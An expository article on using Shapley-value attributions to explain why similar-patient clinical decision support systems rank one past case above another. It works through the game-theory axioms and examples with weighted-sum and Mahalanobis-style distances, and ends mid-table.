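# Shapley-value explanations of similar-patient rankings in clinical decision support, and where their axioms mislead

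## How similar-patient systems rank cases, and what needs explaining

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give clinicians information about a patient to help them decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Some search the records of earlier patients for those who most resemble the current one and list them from most to least similar, often with each patient's treatment and outcome. A clinician reading the list may want to know which characteristics put one earlier patient above another. One way to answer is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here, the players are clinical variables such as age or blood pressure. What the answer means depends on how the system computes similarity.

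The approach is usually called case-based reasoning. The current patient is the *query patient*. Each earlier patient is stored in a case base as a *case*, which records the person's characteristics and symptoms, what the clinicians did, and the outcome. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, describe a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the cases most like the query patient, their treatment serves as a starting point (reuse), the clinician revises it where it does not fit, and the system retains the new patient as a case. They chose the method for their own system, SupportPrim PT, partly because physiotherapists already work this way from memory. Unlike one therapist's memory, a case base can pool the experience of many therapists. The cycle rests on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions.

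A similar-patient system scores every case against the query patient, sorts the scores and displays the top few cases. The score can come from a *similarity measure*, a function that takes two patients and returns a number for how alike they are, or from a *distance*, where a smaller number means a closer match. In the radiotherapy tool in *Knowledge-based radiation therapy treatment planning decision support system*, for example, the clinician uploads a patient's CT images and organ outlines, the program calculates a similarity index, and a web page shows past cases in ranked order.

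There is no agreed list of variables for judging how similar patients are. Sharafoddini, Dubin and Lee (2017), in *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, reviewed 22 studies that predicted patients' health from similar patients. Most used an arbitrary set of variables or whatever the records contained. A later oncology review, *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, likewise treats similarity as dependent on the research aim, the method and the available data.

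### Three forms of similarity measure

The oldest and most readable form is a weighted sum. The designer first defines a local similarity for each variable, a number from 0 to 1 for how close two patients are on that variable alone, and then averages these numbers with weights:

S(q, x) = [w₁s₁(q₁, x₁) + … + wₙsₙ(qₙ, xₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here q is the query patient, x a case, sᵢ the local similarity on variable i and wᵢ its weight. SupportPrim PT has 29 such variables. Its local similarities reflect clinical judgement. Two pain ratings within two points of each other can count as identical, because two points is about the smallest difference that matters to a patient. The similarities can also be nonlinear: exercising five days a week counts as fully similar to exercising six or seven, while no days against one day scores only 0.4. For the weights, Granviken and colleagues built one version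 with equal weights and one with weights derived from data, then settled on expert weights that reflect evidence about prognosis. They adjusted the expert weights on a sample of 14 patients from five clinical types, aiming for each query patient's closest match to be of the same type.

Weights can also come from a prediction model. Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, trained a model on the Norwegian spine surgery registry to predict disability a year after an operation. They used SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value to prediction models, to measure how much each of 22 variables contributed to the predictions. They then used those importances to scale each variable before summing the absolute differences between patients, so that differences in variables more important to the prediction count for more.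 Such a weight describes a variable's importance across a whole set of patients, not its share in placing one case above another.

A quadratic distance lets variables act in pairs:

d²(q, x) = (x − q)′M(x − q)

The term x − q is the column of differences between the case and the query patient, and the prime turns that column into a row. M is a symmetric square table of numbers chosen so that the result is never negative. Each number on the diagonal of M multiplies the squared difference on one variable. Each number off the diagonal multiplies the product of the differences on two variables, so the effect of a gap in one variable depends on the gap in the other. If all the off-diagonal numbers are zero, the formula is again a sum with one term per variable.

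One way to obtain M is to estimate the covariance matrix of the variables in a patient population and invert it. This gives the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts differences that usually occur together. Another is to learn M from pairs of patients that experts consider alike or unlike. Oei, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics*, sampled 2,240 pairs of patients with diabetes, hypertension or abnormal blood lipids and asked two physicians to label each pair similar or dissimilar. After discarding the pairs on which the physicians disagreed, they fitted the measure to make distances small within similar pairs and large within dissimilar ones. They kept only one importance value per variable from this fit and combined these values with bins from clinical guidelines, so that a systolic pressure of 150 lies closer to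 175 than to 125, because both higher readings mean hypertension.

The physicians later tried to pick out the ten retrieved patients from a shuffled list that also held ten random ones. Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.746 among the measure and both physicians, and 0.660 between the physicians alone. But telling close matches from random patients is easier than deciding which of two close matches should come first.

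In the third form, a neural network converts the whole record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system compares embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings scaled to length one, the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so distance and cosine similarity rank cases identically. The network is first trained on some task. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, trained a clinical language model to predict from children's first-day hospital records whether their stay would be short or long, and took the embeddings from that model. This kind of training optimizes the network to separate short stays from long ones, but not to order patients within either group. In their tests, diagnosis strongly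 influenced the closest match, while complications mattered more in longer lists.

Embeddings can use free text, which a weighted sum cannot easily do. Zelina and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, represent each patient as a stack of embedded notes and compare the stacks, so the score has no separate term for creatinine or age. Good predictive performance does not settle which patients should count as neighbours, because it can hide differences between embeddings that change which patients a search retrieves (*A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*, 2026). Some designers keep part of the score interpretable. The tumour-board system in *VISTA Architect* (2026) searches 1,180 patients with three separate scoring components and shows the weight on each.

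### What these systems have achieved

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, used the records of 10,059 patients at a Singapore clinic who had diabetes, hypertension or abnormal blood lipids but no complications yet. Three clinicians agreed on weights from 1 to 10 for 69 variables. For a new patient, the program found the ten nearest cases by weighted Euclidean distance and reported how many of them had developed a complication within five years. On the 3,018 patients held back for testing, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.718. This is the chance that a patient who goes on to have a complication is given a higher predicted risk than one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.695, and a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.764. Without the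 clinicians' weights, the similarity model scored 0.688. Fang and colleagues accepted a lower score than the random forest's in exchange for a prediction that a doctor can explain to a patient as "four in ten people like you".

Clinicians have piloted more recent systems on the ward. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, Rigny and colleagues showed intensive care clinicians three similar patients for each of 25 newly admitted children. The clinicians rated the usefulness of these cases at 4.23 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.41 two weeks later. Rigny and colleagues regard a middling score as a good sign because, they argue, a very high one would mean the cases only confirmed what the clinicians already knew. But a mixture of helpful and irrelevant cases would produce the same average. Their reported accuracy of 0.88 is for a random forest that predicts length of stay, and does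 not measure the quality of the retrieved cases. Their cosine scores are also very close together, averaging 0.724 for the nearest case and 0.72 over the nearest ten, so tiny differences can determine the order of the list.

For each patient, the Norwegian spine system retrieves 50 past patients of the same sex whose age is within five years of the patient's and whose baseline disability is within five points. It found all 50 for 97% of the test cases. Joakimsen and colleagues have registered clinical trials but state that the system's effect on patients is unknown until the results of those trials are reported.

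Randomised trials have tested case-based support for musculoskeletal pain, with mixed results. The selfBACK app uses case-based reasoning to tailor self-management advice. In *Effectiveness of App-Delivered, Tailored Self-management Support for Adults*, a trial in Denmark and Norway, people with low back pain who had the app as well as usual care reported a larger improvement in disability than people with usual care alone. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Self-Management App on Musculoskeletal Health* followed 294 patients in specialist care and found no significant benefit from the app at three months over usual care or untailored advice on a website.

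SupportPrim PT did no better. Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues (2024), in *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain*, randomised 44 physiotherapists to work with or without the system and enrolled 724 patients. After 12 weeks, 55.4% of patients in the SupportPrim group and 54.8% in the control group felt they had improved. More patients in the control group reported a clinically important gain in function (70.3% against 59.7%). That difference was statistically significant, though smaller than the 15% the investigators had set in advance. The case base held only 105 patients throughout the trial. SupportPrim PT also includes a questionnaire-based patient profile and guideline advice, so the result does not isolate the value of the ranking.

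### Three questions about a ranked list

*Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (Klevanger, Bones and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who took part in that trial. One physiotherapist asked, "What factors does the system use to find these similar patients?" The therapist said the match was sometimes evident, but at other times the patients seemed to be listed at random. Therapists blamed the small pool of cases and avoided showing poor matches to their patients.

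A similarity score alone does little to explain a ranking. Bach and Mork (2021), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, showed this with a public diabetes-prediction dataset of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage. They ran one query through a weighted-sum measure and drew bar charts of the local similarities, the weights and the products of the two. The second- and third-ranked cases scored 0.62 and 0.60, but the second owed its score mostly to a close match on glucose, while the third matched less well on glucose and better on body mass index. A clinician who saw only the scores would take the two women for nearly equivalent precedents. This is a single illustrative query, and Bach and Mork did not test whether the charts improved anyone's decisions, but any weighted sum can give similar scores to cases that match on different features.

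A clinician reading a ranked list may want to know why a case is similar or why it ranks above another, and the answers can differ even in the simplest system. Granviken and colleagues work through a calculation for SupportPrim PT with five of its variables. In the table below, points are weight times local similarity, and the last column is the top case's points minus the runner-up's.

| Variable | Weight | Top case, points | Runner-up, points | Difference |
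|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental distress | 8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | −1.6 |
| Expectations | 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | +0.8 |
| Pain sites | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Sleep | 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| Work ability | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 20.4 | 19.2 | +1.2 |
| Similarity score | | 0.93 | 0.87 | |

Mental distress contributes more than any other variable to the top case's similarity score, but it reduces that case's lead over the runner-up. Work ability adds 4 points to the score and nothing to the lead. Sleep contributes most to the lead. An explanation of the score would therefore start with mental distress, while an explanation of the *pairwise comparison* (why one case ranks above another) would start with sleep.

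A breakdown of the similarity score cannot show whether the reason for a ranking matters clinically. It describes the similarity measure, which can rank patients consistently on grounds that have little to do with the decision at hand. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), language models given the five most similar past patients as examples predicted death less often but no more accurately. To check whether a weak search was the cause, the researchers repeated the test with two other retrieval methods.

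### A small example: creatinine, urea and age

With a weighted sum, subtraction answers the pairwise question. A quadratic distance makes it harder, as an example with three variables shows. The variables are age, creatinine and urea; the last two are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, and they tend to rise together. All three are on standardised scales, so their units don't matter. The matrix M has the rows (3, −2, 0), (−2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in the order creatinine, urea, age. It is the inverse of a covariance matrix in which creatinine and urea each have variance 0.6 and their covariance is 0.4, so their correlation is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Age has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with both.

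Write c, u and a for the differences between a case and the query patient in creatinine, urea and age. Multiplying out the matrix formula gives

d² = 3c² + 3u² + a² − 4cu

Case A has creatinine two units above the query patient's, urea one unit above, and the same age, so its differences are (2, 1, 0). Case B has differences (2, 2, 1).

| | 3c² | 3u² | a² | −4cu | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
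| Case A | 12 | 3 | 0 | −8 | 7 |
| Case B | 12 | 12 | 1 | −16 | 9 |

Case A is closer and ranks first. The −4cu column is negative because a patient whose creatinine and urea are both high differs from the query patient in a way that is common in the population, so the measure reduces the distance. The reduction can be large. A case with differences (2, 0, 0), identical to the query patient in urea and age, would have a squared distance of 12 and rank below both A and B.

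Case A ranks above case B because its distance from the query patient is 2 smaller. Age accounts for 1 of that difference, since it adds 1 to B's distance and nothing to A's. The other 1 comes from urea's own term, which is 9 higher for B, and the joint term, which is 8 lower for B. The joint term is a product of creatinine and urea, and creatinine differs from the query patient's by the same amount in both cases.

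## The Shapley value and its axioms

Part of the gap between cases A and B comes from a term that multiplies creatinine by urea, and the distance formula does not divide that term between the two variables. People who produce something together have the same problem when they split the proceeds. Cooperative game theory studies such splits, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for them in *A value for n-person games* (1953).

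A cooperative game with transferable payoff consists of a set N of n players and a function v. A coalition is any subset S of the players, and v(S) is the payoff its members earn by working together. The empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The payoff is transferable if the players can pass it among themselves in any amounts, as they can with money.

Suppose a university hospital, a district hospital and a clinic can apply for a research grant alone or pool their patient records and apply together. If each applied alone, the funder would pay the university hospital €12,000, the district hospital €6,000, and the clinic nothing, because it has too few patients. The university hospital and either partner would jointly receive €24,000. The district hospital and the clinic would jointly receive €6,000, and all three would jointly receive €30,000.

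Two obvious ways of dividing the 30 produce shares that don't add up to 30. If each institution takes what it could earn alone, 12 is left over. If each takes the amount the grant would lose without it, the university hospital takes 24 and the others take 6 each, for a total of 36.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in payoff when that player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time and credits each with its marginal contribution on arrival. In any single order the credits add up to 30, because together they cover the whole change in payoff from no players to all three. A player's credit can depend on the order, however. The clinic adds 12 if it arrives straight after the university hospital and nothing if it arrives first. The rule therefore averages each player's credit over all six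 possible orders.

| Order of joining | University hospital | District hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, district, clinic | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| University, clinic, district | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| District, university, clinic | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| District, clinic, university | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Clinic, university, district | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Clinic, district, university | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 19 | 7 | 4 |

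In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

A player's marginal contribution depends on who has already arrived but not on the order in which they came. Grouping the orders accordingly turns the average into a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

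Here φᵢ(v) is player i's share, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S without player i. The members of S can arrive before player i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can arrive after in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product of these two numbers by n!, the total number of orders, gives the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i. For the university hospital, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining the district hospital, 1/6 for joining the clinic and 1/3 for joining both. Its share is 12/3 + 18/6 + 24/6 + 24/3 = 19, as in the table.

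*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* writes the weight in a form that is easier to interpret.

The formula in this 2026 paper gives each coalition S a weight of one divided by the product of n and the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out player i. This is equivalent to drawing a coalition size first, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size at random. Each very small or very large coalition therefore has a large weight, because there are few others of its size. With the 29 variables of SupportPrim PT, a variable's effect on the empty coalition would have a weight of 1/29, while the 40,116,600 coalitions of 14 other variables would share a total weight of 1/29.

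Weighting every coalition equally gives a different rule, the Banzhaf value. In the grant example, it assigns 19.5, 7.5 and 4.5, a total of 31.5, which is more than the institutions have to divide.

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every coalition. Three players have 8 coalitions, counting the empty one, but 29 have about 537 million. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the general practical limit at about 20 variables. Beyond that, programs can draw random orders of the players and average each player's marginal contributions. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

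### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is only one way to divide a payoff. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, in every game:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of all the players together, so φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
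- Additivity: if v and w are games with the same players, and v + w is the game that pays each coalition v(S) + w(S), then φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Sarpong and Commey, like many recent writers, replace additivity with the stronger axiom of linearity, which also requires that multiplying every payoff by any real number multiplies every share by that number.

Dropping any one of these axioms allows other rules. The Banzhaf value violates only efficiency. An equal split of v(N) among all the players violates only the null-player axiom, since it gives a share to players who contribute nothing. An equal split among the players who are not null, which would give each institution 10, violates only additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that the Shapley value is unique only because it satisfies all the axioms at once.

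Giving each player what they add to the payoff in one fixed order of joining violates only symmetry. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites a more general theorem by the game theorist Robert Weber. It covers rules that satisfy the other three axioms and never give a negative share in a game where joining never lowers the payoff. These rules are exactly the weighted averages of players' contributions over joining orders, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

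### Dividends and the uniqueness proof

The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms breaks a game into very simple ones. For each non-empty group of players T, the unanimity game for T pays 1 to any coalition that contains the whole group and 0 to any other coalition. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. Game theorists call that number the group's *dividend*. It is the part of the payoff that the group creates jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups create:

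d(T) = v(T) − (the sum of the dividends of all smaller groups within T)

The calculation starts with single players, whose dividends are their own payoffs, and works up to larger groups. The university hospital earns 12 alone, the district hospital earns 6 alone, and together they earn 24, so their dividend as a pair is 24 − 12 − 6 = 6.

Now take the unanimity game for T multiplied by d(T). Players outside T never change its payoff, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes those shares add up to d(T), which leaves d(T)/|T| for each member. Additivity then requires a player's share in the original game to be the sum of its shares in these simple games:

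φᵢ(v) = the sum of d(T)/|T| over all groups T that include player i

| Group | Payoff | Dividend | To university hospital | To district hospital | To clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 12 | 12 | 12 | | |
| District | 6 | 6 | | 6 | |
| Clinic | 0 | 0 | | | 0 |
| University, district | 24 | 6 | 3 | 3 | |
| University, clinic | 24 | 12 | 6 | | 6 |
| District, clinic | 6 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
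| All three | 30 | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 30 | 19 | 7 | 4 |

The last dividend is negative because the contributions of the district hospital and the clinic partly overlap. Each adds something to the university hospital's records, but the clinic adds less once the district hospital has joined.

The averaging rule gives the same answer because a group's dividend is added only when its last member arrives. In a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives the dividend equally often. *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) justifies the value in more everyday terms. Any such game can represent players who use costly facilities, and dividing the costs equitably gives the Shapley value.

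### Young's alternative to additivity

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, showed that the theorem can do without it. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with monotonicity. This condition compares two games v and w with the same players. If

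v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)

for every coalition S without player i, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). In words, a player who contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another must not receive less in it. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition.

If a player's marginal contributions are the same in both games, the condition applies in both directions, so the player's shares must be equal. A share can therefore depend only on the player's own marginal contributions. The equal split among non-null players violates this condition. If the funder adds 12 to every grant that involves the university hospital, the total rises to 42 and the district hospital's share rises from 10 to 14, although its marginal contributions have not changed.

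The null-player axiom now follows from the others. In a game where every coalition earns zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, so it also receives zero.

The rest of the proof, which Young set out in an earlier working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), uses induction on the number of groups with dividends. If a player is outside at least one of these groups, removing the dividends of every group that excludes the player gives a simpler game. The player's marginal contributions don't change, so the player's share is the same in both games. Players who belong to every group with a dividend are interchangeable and divide what is left equally.

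Joakimsen and colleagues weighted their variables with SHAP, an attribution method whose designers justified it with a similar theorem. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem's consistency condition as requiring that a variable's share not fall when a change in the model raises the variable's marginal contribution to every coalition. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that also includes an explicit symmetry condition.

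### What the axioms were for in 1953

Shapley's paper was about the worth of taking part in a game. Game theory assumed that players could put a value on every prospect they might face, and having to play another game is one such prospect. Shapley argued that without a value for playing a game, the theory could handle only relatively simple situations. The paper used three axioms instead of four because one of them combined efficiency and the null-player axiom.

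It also took three assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games: utility is objective and transferable, games are cooperative, and coalition payoffs adequately represent a game. All three make sense for the grant. The district hospital can stay out, and the funder has said what the other two would then receive. The hospital's share of 7 is money it can spend or give to a partner.

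Even here, the Shapley value does not guarantee that the players will agree to the split. The university hospital and the clinic receive 23 between them but could earn 24 by leaving the district hospital out. The value measures what each player adds on average, and a group of players may still do better on its own.

Variables fit these assumptions less easily. A distance calculation needs a number for every variable, so to leave creatinine out, someone has to choose an absence rule, a convention for supplying a number in its place. Creatinine's share is also a statement to a reader about the calculation, not something creatinine receives. Efficiency, which for the hospitals means that all the grant money is distributed, therefore requires only that the variables' shares add up to the total being explained.

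Shapley's original theorem also covered only games in which two separate groups never lose by combining. Distances can break this condition. In the kidney example, adding a one-unit difference in urea to a two-unit difference in creatinine reduces the squared distance from 12 to 7. The formula still applies, because later proofs cover any payoffs, including those that fall when a player joins. But we can no longer think of the players as cooperating because they gain by it.

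### How users read the axioms for variables

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the score and a baseline. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) gives the common reading, that the contributions sum to the model's output, which is correct only if the output is zero when no variables are present. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's average output as the baseline. If a case scored 0.93 against an average of 0.70, the shares would add up to 0.23, and a reader who expected them to add up to 0.93 would misread every share.

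The claim that a variable the model ignores gets zero credit comes from the null-player axiom. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) states the axiom for a variable that is completely disconnected from the model's output. But the axiom applies to the game's payoffs, which a variable can affect without appearing in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some ways of setting up the game give credit to variables the model never uses. This can happen when the absence rule uses one variable to infer the value of another. The converse of the axiom is false, because a variable's effects can cancel out. In a two-player game, a variable that adds 6 on its own and subtracts 6 when the other is present has a share of zero.

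The symmetry axiom guarantees equal credit only to variables that are interchangeable in every coalition. Users take it to cover all equally important variables, but equal weights in a similarity measure are not enough. In the SupportPrim PT calculation, expectations, sleep and work ability each have a weight of 4 and each earn the top case 4 points. They are symmetric in a game that divides those points, so they get equal shares. In a game that divides the top case's lead over the runner-up, their shares are 0.8, 1.6 and 0.

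Additivity is useful when a score has several parts. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives the example of a model whose output is a weighted sum of other models' outputs. Its attributions are the sum of those models' attributions, with the same weights. For a ranked list, additivity means that subtracting one case's attribution from another's gives the attribution of the difference between their scores, provided that both games have the same players and each coalition's payoff in the comparison is the difference between its payoffs in the two games. It is more disputed whether additivity is a sensible requirement for a model whose variables interact.

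Biccari and colleagues proved a related result for models with several outputs, which they illustrated with a model that predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from blood measurements. If the four axioms hold for all the outputs together, the attribution for each output can depend only on that output's payoffs. The scores in a ranked list are also outputs of one system, so a Shapley attribution of case A's score cannot take account of case B's score. An explanation of why A ranks above B needs a payoff that includes the comparison.

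### The axioms do not choose the game

All of these results take the players and the payoff of every coalition as given. The axioms determine how to divide the payoff in that game, but not whether it is the right game for the question.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two variables, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If an absent variable takes the value 0, the output is 0 unless both variables are present, and each gets a share of 1/2. If an absent first variable instead takes the value 1, while an absent second variable still takes the value 0, the first variable is a null player and the second gets the whole output. The model and its inputs are the same in both games, and both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

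Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because many games are possible, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a justification for any one attribution method. The theorem is still true, and it rules out other divisions once the game is fixed. But their objection holds against anyone who cites the axioms as proof that a variable deserves a particular share, because the choice of payoff also has to be justified. In a similar-patient system, the payoff could be, for example, the case's similarity score, its lead over another case or its position in the list.

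## Attributing the similarity between two patients to variables

Any function that scores two patients can define a game. Take the query patient and one case, choose a coalition of variables, keep the case's values for those variables and replace its other values with stand-ins. The coalition's payoff is the score of this altered case against the query patient. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, set out this construction for image search engines, where the players are patches of a picture:

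v(S) = d(x, mask(y, S))

Here x is the query, y is a retrieved item, d is the score, and mask(y, S) is y with everything outside S replaced. (The paper describes the mask as replacing the parts inside S, but its formula for the Shapley values fits only a mask that keeps those parts. Replacing them instead would reverse the sign of every Shapley value.) To calculate the values, a program only has to run the similarity measure on altered records, so it needs no access to the measure's internals.

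*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which current practice mostly follows, although researchers had treated a model's inputs as players before. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one number for each input, and that only Shapley values meet their conditions within that form. Their payoff for a set of variables is the model's average output given the values of those variables. If the query patient stays fixed, a similarity measure is a function of the case alone, so general SHAP software can explain it like any other model.

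In the Norwegian spine system, Joakimsen and colleagues used SHAP only to set the weights in the distance between patients. Explaining that distance takes a separate calculation.

### Masking the case, the query patient or both

Hamilton and colleagues' formula masks the retrieved item. Swapping the two arguments masks the query instead, and another version masks both images, treating each image's patches as separate players. Two patient records usually contain the same variables, so a designer can also treat creatinine as one player and mask it in both records at once.

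The choice makes no difference if the measure depends only on the differences between two patients and each stand-in is the other patient's value, because an absent variable then has a difference of zero whichever record the program alters. With other stand-ins, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the query patient's creatinine is one unit above the population average and a case's is three units above, while both patients have average urea and age. The kidney example's formula gives a squared distance of 3 × 2² = 12 between them. The table uses the population average as the stand-in.

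| Record masked | Squared distance, creatinine absent | Squared distance, creatinine present | Creatinine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Query patient | 27 | 12 | −15 |
| Both | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Masking the case's creatinine value measures the effect of the case having that value instead of an average one. Masking the query patient's value measures the same effect for the query patient, who would be even further from the case with an average value. Masking both values measures the mismatch between them. For a ranked list, masking the case's value is the natural choice because the query patient is the same in every row.

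The stand-in can also come from a competing result. Hamilton and colleagues explained why their search engine matched two pictures of guitar players. With no competing picture as a reference, the explanation highlighted the guitar. When they took the stand-ins from the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, the explanation highlighted the player.

Explanations of similarity have been tested on images by blurring the 30% of pixels that each method rated most important and measuring the effect on similarity. On four image networks, a version of SHAP that groups pixels into squares scored between 0.16 and 0.30, and an earlier method designed for image search scored between 0.11 and 0.22. The test evaluates an attribution with the same kind of masking that produced it. It used no patient records and did not involve people reading the explanations.

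Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below replace each absent variable's value with the query patient's own. The empty coalition is then a case identical to the query patient, at distance zero, so the shares add up to the whole distance. Using a different rule for absent variables gives different shares.

### Weighted sums

When a variable joins a coalition in a weighted-sum measure, only its own term changes. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and averaging over orders has no effect. If rᵢ is the local similarity that the measure uses when variable i is absent, then

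φᵢ = wᵢ(sᵢ − rᵢ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Lundberg and Lee give the equivalent result for linear prediction models: each input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. They print the model's intercept as the baseline, but the baseline and shares add up to the prediction only if the baseline is the model's average output. In a similarity measure, the local similarities replace the input values, because the score is usually not linear in age or pain ratings themselves.

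The fourth-ranked patient in the SupportPrim PT calculation by Granviken and colleagues scored 13.6 out of 22 points. The table divides that score among the variables, relative to three references: no similarity, a perfect match with the query patient, and the average local similarity of the four cases. Shares are in points, before division by the total weight.

| Variable | Weight | Local similarity | Against 0 | Against a perfect match | Against the average |
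|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental distress | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Expectations | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Pain sites | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Sleep | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Work ability | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | 22 | | 13.6 | −8.4 | −3.7 |

Mental distress contributes the most when the reference is zero and nothing when the reference is the average. Expectations tie for last place in the first list of shares but have the largest effect in the other two. These changes come entirely from the reference, not from the Shapley formula. The shares against zero are the products of weight and local similarity that Bach and Mork drew as bars.

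Shapley values therefore add little to a bar chart of the terms when the measure is a weighted sum. The same is true of the Norwegian distance, which adds up scaled absolute differences. Each variable's share is its own scaled difference, which a program can display without calculating Shapley values.

### Quadratic distances

In a quadratic distance, a variable's marginal contribution depends on which others are present. In *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) give a short formula for the average contribution over all orders, so calculating it takes less computation than it appears to. To find which variables make an observation an outlier, they divided its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean among the variables, giving absent variables their mean values.

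The formula follows from the dividends. Let dₖ be the difference between the case and the query patient in variable k, and Mⱼₖ the number in row j and column k of the matrix. Multiplying out the squared distance gives a term Mₖₖdₖ² for each variable and a term 2Mⱼₖdⱼdₖ for each pair. An absent variable has a difference of zero, so every term that contains it disappears. The single-variable terms are therefore the dividends of single variables, the pair terms are the dividends of pairs, and larger groups have no dividends. The Shapley value splits each pair's dividend equally, which gives variable k its own term plus Mⱼₖdⱼdₖ for every other variable j. Taking out the common factor dₖ leaves

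φₖ = dₖ × (Mₖ₁d₁ + Mₖ₂d₂ + … + Mₖₙdₙ)

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser derive the same result from marginal contributions. When variable k joins a coalition, the squared distance changes by Mₖₖdₖ² plus 2Mⱼₖdⱼdₖ for each variable j already there. Each j comes before k in half of all orders, so the factor of 2 cancels on average.

Their proof works for distances from any fixed point, so the query patient can replace the mean. The formula also holds if M is a symmetric matrix learned from pairs of similar and dissimilar patients instead of an inverse covariance matrix. The computation for each variable's share grows in proportion to the number of variables, even though the number of coalitions doubles with each variable added.

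Mayrhofer and Filzmoser tried their method on data for 245 cars from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*. For one model, the Ssangyong Rodius, acceleration contributed most to the distance because its value had been wrongly recorded as zero. Attributing a patient's distance to individual variables could expose a mistyped laboratory value in the same way.

For the two cases in the kidney example, the formula gives:

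| | Creatinine | Urea | Age | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 × (3×2 − 2×1) = 8 | 1 × (−2×2 + 3×1) = −1 | 0 | 7 |
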